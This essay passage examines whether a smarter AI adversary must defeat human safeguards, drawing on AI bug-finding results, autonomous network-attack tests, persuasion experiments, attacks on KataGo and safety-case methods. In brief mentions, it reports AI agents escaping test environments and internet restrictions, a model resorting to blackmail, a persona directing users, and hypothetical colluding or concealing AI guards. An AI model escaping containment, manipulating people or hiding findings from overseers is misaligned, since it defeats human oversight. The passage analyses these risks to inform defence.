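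The oldest flaw Carlini and colleagues report had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. It would have let an attacker crash a machine over a network. The model found it during about a thousand runs, which together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost less than $50, but they warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight. An attacker couldn't have known in advance which run would succeed, and so would have had to pay for the failed runs too.

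Another flaw was in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service uses. A programmer made the underlying mistake in 2003, and a revision of the code in 2010 turned it into a security flaw. Researchers had fed FFmpeg millions of randomly generated video files and watched for crashes, and some had written papers about how to test such software. They and every human reviewer missed the flaw for 16 years, partly because real videos never come close to triggering it. The model found this flaw and several others in several hundred runs, costing about $10,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical and thought it would be hard to use in a serious attack.

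The model's advantage came partly from being able to make many attempts, but skill mattered as well. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, tried several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks and succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. People far less skilled than the reviewers could also benefit from what the model found. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

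### How many of the flaws were real?

Anthropic was reporting on its own product, and outsiders could check very little at first, because fewer than 1% of the flaws had been repaired by April and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers. The company did hire security specialists to review 198 of the model's reports by hand, and they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of cases.

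Anthropic published fuller figures in May in *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on its work with about 50 partner organisations to repair such flaws. The model had searched more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported 23,019 possible flaws, 6,202 of which it rated high or critical in severity. Human reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They judged that 1,587 (about 91%) were real and 1,094 (62%) were as serious as the model had rated them.

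Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about security flaws, compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger about five months after the project began (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). By then Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, but its ledger listed only 2,736. Programmers had repaired 202 of those, and Anthropic had withdrawn 245.

Garrity cites the many withdrawals as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claim that about 91% of findings were real. The withdrawn findings make up 9% of the ledger, which would fit that claim, but about 2,100 others were still awaiting a confirmed repair, and some of those may also be wrong. He has stronger evidence that the model exaggerated the flaws' severity. Among findings rated by both the model and the software's maintainers, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated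 only 51.3% that way. Anthropic's dashboard also counted 421 repaired flaws, which didn't match another of its own totals.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier also objects that Anthropic withheld data and asked people to trust it. He accepts that the model was finding many flaws, some of them dangerous, but denies that it was better at this than other models. If he is right, Anthropic's marketing was misleading, but this hardly affects the smarter-adversary argument, because more people could become capable adversaries if several AI systems can find flaws that reviewers missed.

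The results for curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, were much less dramatic. Its maintainers expected a long list of flaws from Mythos but got five, according to Stenberg (2026) in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. After several hours of work, his team concluded that one was a real security flaw of low severity, another was an ordinary bug, and the other three were false alarms about shortcomings that curl's documentation already described. Stenberg read a report that the model had generated but did not use the model himself, so he could not fully judge what it could do, as Security Affairs points out in *The world's most "Dangerous" AI, Anthropic's Mythos, found only one flaw*.

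Mythos also missed flaws in curl. According to SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl*, a community effort that followed Mythos's report led to a release that fixed 18 flaws, four of medium severity and 14 of low severity. One had been in curl for 25 years, so it was already there when Mythos searched the code. Code can therefore still have flaws after a clean report from an AI, just as it can after one from a person.

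In November 2026 another Anthropic service sent the curl team 45 claimed flaws. The team accepted five as low-severity security flaws, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found that three weren't bugs at all. For the remaining one, the suggested repair would have created the weakness the report warned about. Stenberg notes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a security flaw. He adds that AI systems tend to find problems no user has run into, which often makes them less important. They do matter less if the only concern is accidents, but an attacker may be looking for them.

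### Overlooked or beyond recognition?

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, provides the clearest evidence on whether experts could understand what the model found. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) says that Firefox 150 fixed 271 security flaws found by an early version of Mythos Preview. Firefox 148 had fixed 22 found by Opus 4.6. Mozilla's team judged Mythos Preview as capable as the world's best security researchers, but saw no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

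These flaws therefore pass the test. People missed them because skilled reviewers are scarce and reading code carefully is slow, but could repair them once they knew about them. The same is true of the OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws, which Carlini and colleagues explain in ordinary technical terms. A search can also produce something strange that experts understand only after investigating, such as the evolved radio, but Mozilla's account describes nothing even that strange.

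If Mozilla's judgement is right for all 271 flaws, human researchers could have found every one of them. Suppose these flaws are typical of what Mythos Preview can find in Firefox, and that a share *x* of such flaws are beyond human researchers. The chance of seeing none of those among 271 would be (1 − *x*)²⁷¹, which falls to 5% when *x* is about 1.1%. So the share is probably no more than about one in a hundred. This limit applies only to flaws that Mythos Preview can find, and a much more capable system might find others.

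This evidence could be biased, because people check the model's reports and might reject a real flaw that they couldn't understand. Carlini and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by concentrating on a kind of flaw that software can confirm automatically. The software detects when a reported flaw makes the program misbehave, so an incomprehensible flaw would have shown up as a confirmed fault that nobody could explain. However, because they chose flaws that are easy to confirm, their results are weaker evidence about other kinds.

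Mozilla predicts that future AI models will not find entirely new kinds of flaw that people can't understand. Programmers build Firefox from separate parts so that people can reason about whether each part is correct. Mozilla concludes that the browser contains a finite number of defects and that defenders can now hope to find them all. The modular design is a good reason to expect that people will be able to understand the flaws in such software, but this reasoning doesn't cover a safeguard that depends on human psychology or unfamiliar physics. Mozilla also warns that code written with AI could become too complicated for people to understand.

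A flaw can do harm even if people can understand and repair it. According to Anthropic's update, flaws rated high or critical took two weeks to repair on average. By the time of the update, the company had reported 530 such flaws to maintainers, who had repaired 75. Some maintainers asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. An adversary who found the same flaws first could have used them before they were repaired, so even the weaker form of the argument can be a serious concern.

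### An attack on a network that nobody defended

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether Mythos Preview could also carry out a long attack by itself. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that an attacker could take over completely in 32 steps. AISI estimated a human would need about 20 hours to do this. Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

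In May a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in three. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* also reports that the newer version completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. No model had completed it before. With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and the improvement from three to six could be due to chance. The first successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence that the newer version was more capable.

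The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders or defensive software. The model began with access to them, and AISI did not penalise actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI listed the same limitations in July and was by then planning tests with active defences.

Those defences could make a large difference, because a long attack gives defenders many chances to notice it. If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5% chance of being detected, the attacker would finish unnoticed only about 19% of the time. Nobody has measured the actual chance of detection for these models, and an attacker might move more carefully if it had defenders to avoid.

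These tests don't show that an AI found anything people had missed, because AISI's experts built the networks and already understood every weakness they had put in them. The tests do show that a system can combine many known kinds of action for hours without human help, at least when nobody opposes it. In 2026, AI agents under test also reached outside systems that their testers had thought were closed to them, and the developers attributed several of these cases to misconfiguration.

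### Persuading people

Human judgement is often the last safeguard, such as when someone has to approve a payment or decide whether an AI system should get more access. The AI-box games gave only anecdotes about how well an AI could influence such a person. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with skilled humans in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people.

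In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, before and after a typed conversation with a partner arguing for it. The partner was either a person or an AI model, assigned at random, and Hackenburg and colleagues did not tell participants which. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The AI models arguing for the proposal were instructed to rely on information. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

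The table shows how much each group changed agreement compared with the non-political chat, and by how many points AI did better. AI's lead over the coached debaters comes only from the experiment they took part in.

| Human persuaders | People | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
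| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the first two experiments, no individual persuader's estimated effect exceeded the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

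Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours studying how the AI had beaten them. They used a tool that let them talk to the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only about one point, which could have been chance.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been speed. It wrote about 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write replies of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also reduced the AI's factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the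 size of the effect, although that alone doesn't prove that the claims caused it.

Experts could recognise what the AI was doing, so these results don't suggest that its arguments were beyond human understanding. The experts could not match it at full speed, but they could remove its advantage by slowing it down. A laboratory that has to let people talk to a possibly hostile AI could therefore limit the length and speed of the AI's replies. This would not make the AI harmless, since the restricted version was still as persuasive as a champion debater. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

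In the final experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed the participants again in September 2026. For those who had discussed policy, usually about ten months earlier, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations after about four and a half months. Making a guard wait before acting on a conversation might therefore help. But the survey doesn't show how much of the effect disappears in the first few days, and a real adversary could keep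 talking to the guard in the meantime.

Unlike a guard, the participants also had no duty to resist, and little depended on their answers. A trained guard who knows that an AI wants something might be harder to persuade, while someone who has worked with a helpful AI for months might be easier. We can't infer how often either would open the door from a 13-point average shift in opinion about a public policy.

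### The superhuman player that missed a hole

Step 3 of the argument is that a more capable adversary is more likely to find a hole. Go provides an exception. KataGo is a program that plays Go much better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained other programs specifically to beat KataGo, which won more than 97% of their games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The adversaries did not play Go well in general, but they led KataGo into serious blunders.

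Human experts could understand the strategy and use it to consistently beat superhuman Go programs without a computer's help. It also worked against other strong programs that the attackers had not trained against. Someone judging only by playing strength would have been almost certain that KataGo would win.

But KataGo was trained to win ordinary games, not to search for holes in its own play, while the attackers trained solely to beat it. Access to KataGo and repeated attempts made up for their weakness at Go. The result shows that a system can be very strong in a field and still have large holes that a weaker opponent can find. It doesn't show that a superhuman agent would be bad at finding holes if it tried.

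This result offers some hope to people facing a more capable AI, because the AI might have similar weaknesses. But to look for them in the same way, people would need a copy of the AI, or something very like it, to practise on. The result is also a reason not to rely on a superhuman AI as a guard, since an intruder might get past it without being cleverer than it is.

KataGo's developer tried to remove the weakness by training the program on examples of the attack, but Wang and colleagues found that it persisted. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust? (2024)* reports that a new attacker won 65% of its games against a version of KataGo from December 2023. The developer added more examples in February 2024, but another attacker won 56% of its games against a version from that May, even though KataGo searched 16 times as much per move as in the earlier test. Both figures are well below 97%, so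 the training may have made the attack harder, but it did not remove the weakness.

KataGo therefore passes only half of the test. Experts could understand the flaw well enough to exploit it by hand, but this did not give them a reliable way to fix it. The maintainers of curl can usually find and change the faulty lines in their program, whereas KataGo's play comes from millions of numbers adjusted in training, with no single faulty line to correct. Its developer could train it on more examples of the attack, but had no guarantee that it would resist the next variation.

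## Can the argument be tested, or does it explain away any evidence?

The attackers who beat KataGo could find out whether it had a hole by playing against it. Nobody can do that with a superintelligence. If a critic shows that the machine couldn't make a virus without a laboratory, a proponent can answer that it would attack the power grid instead. If the critic shows that engineers can run the grid by hand, the proponent can answer that the machine would bribe the engineers. After twenty rounds the proponent may be as confident as before, because they can always reply that the machine would think of something else.

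A proponent can give that reply about a good safeguard as easily as about a bad one, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. An amateur's failure to break his own cipher is similarly uninformative, because he could fail whether the cipher is strong or weak. If the reply were always sufficient, no analysis could be evidence that something is safe.

### What a refuted attack is worth

Treating evidence this way violates the rules of probability, because anyone who would worry more if a search found a hole has to worry less if it finds none.

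Suppose a proponent thinks there is an 80% chance that a safeguard has a hole, and a 25% chance that a planned review will find one. If the review finds a hole, the 80% becomes 100%. The average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is, must equal the present one:

0.80 = 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × P(hole | clean review).

The estimate after a clean review therefore has to be about 73%. A proponent who stays at 80% has made a mistake.

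The proponent may answer that a human reviewer has only a 1% chance of finding the hole if there is one. In that case a clean review lowers the 80% to 79.8%, and fifty independent clean reviews lower it only to about 71%. The reasonable version of "it would think of something else" is therefore a claim that people can think of only a tiny part of the attacks that exist.

Someone who claims that human ideas for attacks hardly ever work can't also present such ideas as strong support for the argument. The claim can be tested. Researchers could collect systems that attackers eventually broke, look up the threats the designers had listed beforehand, and count how often the successful attack was on the list. If it usually was, refuting everything on a list should be reassuring.

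Refuting a list of attacks is also more reassuring if the same obstacle blocks them all. If all twenty fail because the machine has no way to send a signal out of the room, many attacks that nobody has listed will fail too.

A critic can also accept that the attacks would work but show that people could carry them out just as well, so extra intelligence adds nothing. If nobody could name an attack that a cleverer attacker would do better, that would be evidence against step 3. Proponents can now name many such attacks, at least in software.

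### The Mechanize essay

Barnett and colleagues, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, argue that the theory in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is unfalsifiable. They have a stake in the matter, since their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. They agree that demanding an actual hostile superintelligence as proof would be unreasonable. But they think a theory about how training shapes an AI should make predictions about present systems that could turn out to be false. They call a theory that only makes predictions about future superintelligences "functionally unfalsifiable".

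Barnett and colleagues object mainly to step 4, the machine's motive. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training will give an AI aims very different from human ones. Their online supplement lists cases they think support this, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and ChatGPT flattering its users after an update. Barnett and colleagues reply that these behaviors are rare and resemble familiar human vices, so they fit a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives.

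S.K.'s line-by-line commentary, *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, gives a stranger example. GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which told users to post messages about it on Reddit. But neither side had said in advance which behaviour would count as alien and which as human, so each can fit almost any new incident into its own theory. The incidents in 2026 when AI agents reached outside systems during tests can also be read either way. A fairer test would require both sides to write down their predictions before a new model appears.

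The predictions would also have to be ones that rival theories don't make. A commenter on the essay by Barnett and colleagues argues that Yudkowsky's institute deserves no credit for predicting that AI systems would exploit badly designed rewards, because researchers had known for years that they did. In a 1998 experiment, a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle was rewarded for moving towards a target but not penalised for moving away, so it collected rewards by riding in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

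The book also compares training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream. Barnett and colleagues think training gives much finer control. Evolution can only select genes, which contain nothing that a brain learns during its life, whereas training adjusts every number in an AI's network. They compare training to raising a child in a culture that condemns lending money at interest. The child will very probably grow up to condemn it too. One reader objected that developers adjust all those numbers using a simple scoring rule, which would fit easily into DNA. Being able to change every number doesn't help developers much if they don't know which settings produce good aims. Researchers can at least measure how far training determines behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

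### Cookies at the office

Yudkowsky and Soares think a chatbot's friendliness is poor evidence about its aims, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that the same reasoning would make a coworker's homemade cookies suspicious. Sharing food could be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe in such a plot without specific evidence.

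A generous colleague and a careful poisoner would both bring cookies that look harmless, so seeing the cookies gives us no reason to change our minds about which one we are dealing with. We trust the colleague because we know that very few people poison their colleagues. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often training produces an AI with hostile aims. When a chatbot behaves well, someone who began by thinking hostile aims very unlikely can reasonably keep thinking so, but someone who began at 50% may have little reason to change that estimate.

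Good behaviour would be much better evidence if a hostile AI found it hard to sustain. If such an AI revealed its hostility in one conversation in a million, the chance of it getting through ten million without doing so would be about one in 22,000. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day, in situations the training data never covered, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone.

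S.K. replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so a model that tried would gain nothing. If an AI would turn hostile only when it could win, millions of conversations in which it couldn't win don't test whether it would turn hostile. But the reply assumes that the AI always judges its chances correctly. Researchers can test that assumption by putting a model in a sealed imitation of the real world and making it believe that it could succeed. They would also have to check that the model did not recognise the imitation.

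### Forecasting the end without the steps

A forecast can be tested even if it leaves out the method. For example, if someone says that Stockfish will beat an amateur but can't predict any of its moves, a single game can still prove them wrong.

People who can forecast an outcome can often also forecast something about what happens before it. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where the asteroid will be next week. A spectator watching Stockfish play an amateur can't predict its next move, but still expects its position to improve as the game goes on, and should grow less confident that it will win if the amateur wins a queen.

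Nobody can say in which minute a radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay, but it will almost certainly do so within an hour. That forecast has a deadline, so an atom still intact the next day would be strong evidence against it. The forecast that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence has a condition instead of a deadline, so years without a superintelligence don't count against it. To make it testable sooner, its proponents would have to say what they expect to see in the systems that come just before a superintelligence.

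Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls Yudkowsky's claim that nanotechnology, the building of machines from individual molecules, would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". That failed prediction is a reason to trust Yudkowsky's dates less, but it does not refute a different argument about AI. As Shariatmadari says, a "serial doom-monger" can still be right.

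Confident sceptics have also been wrong. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It*, quotes an interview in which Kasparov asked whether anyone could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview in place of the journalist. Machines can now do all of these things, however well or badly, so he was wrong to assume that the limits of the machines he knew applied to all machines.

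### Tests at a smaller scale

Nobody can safely test the argument by releasing a hostile superintelligence to see whether it wins. In a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler contrasts this with landing a spacecraft, where engineers can try again after a crash if they have a few years and a few hundred million dollars. *AI Ethics*, a review from Ethics Unwrapped at the University of Texas, grants that Yudkowsky and Soares are badly handicapped in supporting their claims, because a superintelligence may never exist, and if it does, it may work in ways people can't foresee or even understand.

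But people often learn about disasters from smaller events. For example, scientists who explode one nuclear bomb in a desert can work out a good deal about what a hundred would do to cities. Researchers could test the smarter-adversary argument in a similar way. They could ask people or AI systems at one level of ability to design safeguards, then have increasingly capable attackers try to defeat them, each with the same time and access. Before each stronger attacker began, the researchers would use the earlier results to predict its success rate. If the predictions held through several increases in ability, it would be reasonable to trust predictions about attackers slightly stronger than those tested.

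Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that results from weak systems will carry over to one that could kill everyone. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal website Lawfare, Kraus (2025) says they don't make clear why they expect a clean break between the two. Barnett and colleagues give Microsoft as an example of something in between, because it would be hard to switch off but could not easily take over the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, during which developers can find and correct problems, as developers did while making language models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

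That record shows that correction works on systems that can't yet defeat their makers, but not whether it would work on one that could. A smooth series of results would make a sudden jump in ability less likely. It would be weaker evidence about motive, because a system that behaves well only until it can win would produce the same results.

### Could a smarter defender save us?

The argument also applies to defenders, since a smarter defender may find protections that we can't imagine. Kraus thinks there could easily be billions of highly competent AI agents by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some could resist it. Others could help researchers give later systems good aims. Cheap, fast models could also read a more capable system's memory, outputs and emails for signs of malice.

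Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI clever enough to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous and "would not be trustworthy". They also claim that people can't tell correct solutions from wrong ones, and that AI systems might conspire with each other and leave people out. Kraus finds the claim about judging solutions rather bold, and thinks it is hard to rule out an AI that is both useful enough to help and safe enough to use.

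The strength of the reply about trust depends on whether people can check the help they get. If a dishonest locksmith says a hinge is loose, the owner can look at it, but if he says nothing else is wrong with the door, the owner has only his word. AI systems have already given help that can be checked, by reporting software flaws that maintainers could confirm and repair. Maintainers still have to check the proposed repairs, as the curl team's experience showed.

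Having several AI guards helps only if they would not all fail together. Suppose each of five guards has a 20% chance of siding with the adversary. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five side with it is about one in 3,000. If the guards are copies of one model, it could be as high as 20%.

A smarter defender might think of protections that people have missed, but those can't protect anyone yet, and the safeguard may already have a hole that nobody has noticed. The appeal to a smarter defender therefore undermines the claim that the adversary will almost certainly win, but it isn't a reason to trust any particular safeguard today. It would become one only if a defender of roughly the adversary's ability were in place before the attack and people could check its work.

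### Could the case for doom have a hole?

If careful people can miss a hole in a safeguard, the careful people who wrote the case for doom can also miss one in their argument. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, finds three stated premises in Yudkowsky and Soares's book: a superintelligence could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and all existing plans to prevent this will fail. The review adds two that the book barely defends: nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to pursue long-term goals, and it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. If each of the five had an independent 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be only 59%, although disaster might still come in some other way.

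The reviewer, who has a five-year-old, finds the first premise easy to accept. Children don't know what gives them away, such as the glue on their hands, and their plans to trap a parent in a room fail because they don't know what it would take. But parents are also stronger than small children and control the house, so the comparison shows what intelligence, experience and resources achieve together. The case for doom needs more than that if the machine starts without resources.

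Ord and colleagues' formula for a possibly unsound analysis applies here too. According to Kraus, Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of dying at the hands of AI. Suppose that figure is correct if the reasoning behind it is sound, and that the risk is otherwise 10%. With a one-in-five chance of a serious flaw, the overall risk is

0.8 × 0.995 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.816.

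If there is an even chance of a flaw, the estimate is about 55%. Doubt lowers an estimate close to 100% for the same reason it raises an estimate of one in a billion. It makes near-certainty hard to defend, but the remaining probability can still be alarming. S.K. argues that even a 20% chance of genocide, with an 80% chance of utopia, would be too high to justify building the machine.

Shariatmadari cites Malthus's population forecast and the Y2K computer bug, which give some historical support for doubting predictions of disaster. The Y2K case is less clear than it looks, because programmers spent years repairing software before 2000. A predicted disaster may fail to happen because people acted on the warning.

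The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. An adversary will look for a hole in a safeguard and exploit it, while nothing exploits a hole in the case for doom. But people who act on a false alarm may give up medicines and other benefits that AI would have brought. Kraus concludes that "uncertainty cuts both ways", and that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

### What would count for or against it?

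Several observations could reasonably change someone's confidence in the argument before anyone builds a superintelligence. The last two in the table concern the machine's motive and whether its makers could detect that motive.

| Observation | Supports the argument if | Weakens it if |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger attackers search old code that weaker ones have already searched | they find many more serious flaws | they find few or none |
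| Defenders keep repairing the same system | the next serious flaw costs no more to find | each flaw costs much more than the last |
| Experts study flaws that software has confirmed | some remain a mystery to them | they can explain them all |
| Attackers defeat a safeguard | the designers had not listed the method | the method was on their list |
| Researchers plant a hidden aim in an AI for others to find | inspectors do worse as models improve | inspectors do as well or better |
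| Developers predict a new model's conduct from tests on the old one | the predictions often fail | the predictions hold |

Mythos Preview found far more flaws in Firefox than the weaker Opus 4.6 had. This looks like the supporting result in the first row, but the comparison is fair only if both models searched the same code with similar effort. A more informative test would be to run the next model on the code that Mythos Preview has already searched. If it finds another few hundred old and serious flaws, reviewers should expect the model after it to find more. If several successively stronger models find almost nothing, Mozilla's hope of finding every flaw will seem much more reasonable.

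Researchers can estimate how many flaws remain by comparing two independent searches. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and another finds 50, and 30 flaws are on both lists. The second team found half of the flaws that the first team found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total near 100. Together the teams found 80, leaving about 20. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimated total would be 1,000, with nearly 900 still to find.

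This method assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out flaws that neither team could ever find. Repeating the search with a much stronger team would show how far off the first estimate was.

Even if experts could explain every flaw, that would weaken only the claim that superior minds use methods beyond human understanding. In *Highlights From the Comments on AI Doom*, the Deep Dish blogger, who no longer considers himself a doomer, agrees with Deutsch that no knowledge is forever beyond people. Yet he admits he has no "ironclad proof" that an advanced AI would be no more dangerous than a human psychopath. He thinks such an AI could make a great deal of progress by thinking very fast about what people already know, before it needed any experiments.

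These observations are useful only if people have time to make them. The Argument accepts that waiting for proof would be too risky if a laboratory might suddenly create superintelligence by accident, but considers that possibility the weakest part of the book's case. If progress is gradual, each new generation of models would add a result to every row of the table while developers could still change course.

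## What should a careful person do when no hole can be found?

People often have to decide whether to rely on a safeguard before they know how far to trust it. The householder who can't pick the front lock still has to go away for two weeks. Several precautions help even against a locksmith much cleverer than the householder, and each addresses a different part of the argument.

### Precautions that do not require being cleverer

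The owner can brick up the back door. That removes any holes it had, including those nobody had noticed (step 2), and gives a burglar fewer places to try (step 5). OpenAI has applied this principle to training its most capable models. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers should not rely on a sealed test environment alone, and that for now they should train their most capable models without live internet access.

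A defender can still overlook an opening. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi quotes a press report that one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions in September and put questions to a public chatbot. People also tend to remove restrictions, because they are inconvenient every day but may prove useful only once. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi predicts that competition will push companies to give AI systems more autonomy and to take people out of decisions once they no longer contribute much.

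Engineers deal with flaws they can't see by leaving a margin. If they expect a bridge to carry 100 tonnes, they may build it to carry 300. The flaw remains, but an adversary needs more resources to exploit it (step 5). Margins can also apply to test results. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi argues that no group of testers can draw out a model's abilities as thoroughly as the internet will after release, so developers should set their danger thresholds lower than the tests alone suggest.

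A safety margin protects only against the kind of attack it was designed for. The largest version of SIKE had far more possible keys than the smallest, which would have been a large margin against guessing. But the extra keys added less than a day to the time Castryck and Decru's attack needed.

Another precaution is to have able attackers search for holes before the adversary does and to repair what they find, so that fewer holes remain (step 2). OpenAI says it has teams of its strongest models try to escape from its test environments. This is a better check than a search by people who know less than the adversary, but copies of one model may all miss the same hole. A model that wanted to escape might also not report what it found, so the searchers need to be independent of the adversary as well as of each other.

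The owner can also take the cash to the bank. This is consistent with all six steps, because it accepts that somebody may get in and limits the loss if they do. But the owner has to know what else an intruder could take, such as a laptop that holds the password to the bank account.

Unlike householders, AI developers can decline to create the adversary, in which case steps 3 to 5 don't apply. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) quotes a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, who would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports a similar condition, that nobody should pursue AI that improves itself without human involvement until it can be done safely. However, one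 developer's restraint does not stop another from going ahead. Someone also still has to judge when it can be done safely, and the smarter-adversary argument casts doubt on that judgement.

Altman and Brockman also propose a middle course between building and not building, an industry-wide limit on how far AI may surpass people, which could rise as safeguards improve. That would weaken step 3 by keeping the adversary's advantage small. They suggest defining the limit by combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' perplexity scores are hard to compare and that the measure misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable while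 its perplexity stayed within the limit.

### Writing down the doubts

Several of these precautions usually work together, and somebody has to judge whether the combination is enough. In some industries where failures kill people, the developer sets out the reasons in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) suggests that developers of the most advanced AI systems could use one to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release.

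A safety case shows which claim each piece of evidence supports, but someone who sets out to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for evidence that it is. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein propose basing confidence on removing doubts instead. In this approach, now called eliminative argumentation, the developer lists every reason the claim might be false and then tries to show that each one doesn't apply.

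Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, calls these reasons for doubt defeaters and sorts them by what they attack. For example, a homeowner might claim that nobody without a key can enter the house while the family is away. An open skylight would rebut the claim itself. Evidence that the lock is secure would be undermined if the locksmith had tested a different model. If the lock is excellent but the hinges are on the outside, the evidence is true but the claim doesn't follow from it. Goodenough calls this an undercutting defeater. The owner answers the first doubt by closing the skylight, the second by having the installed lock tested, and the third by fitting new hinges.

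BlackBerry QNX, which makes operating systems for cars and medical devices, has asked engineers to argue that a system is unsafe. Engineers, like everyone else, tend to find evidence for what they are trying to show, and according to the company's *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, this method puts that bias to good use. The paper is the company's own account and not a controlled comparison, but the reasoning is sensible, and the method is a practical way to encourage the security mindset.

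The weak point is a reason that nobody wrote down. Suppose a safety case lists 20 doubts, and after all the work on them each still has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being a real hole. Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a hole that isn't on the list. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one hole is

1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.9 ≈ 11.8%.

Making the answers to all 20 listed doubts ten times more reliable would lower the overall risk only to 10.2%. An outsider who thinks of a new kind of doubt may therefore help more than another year of work on those 20.

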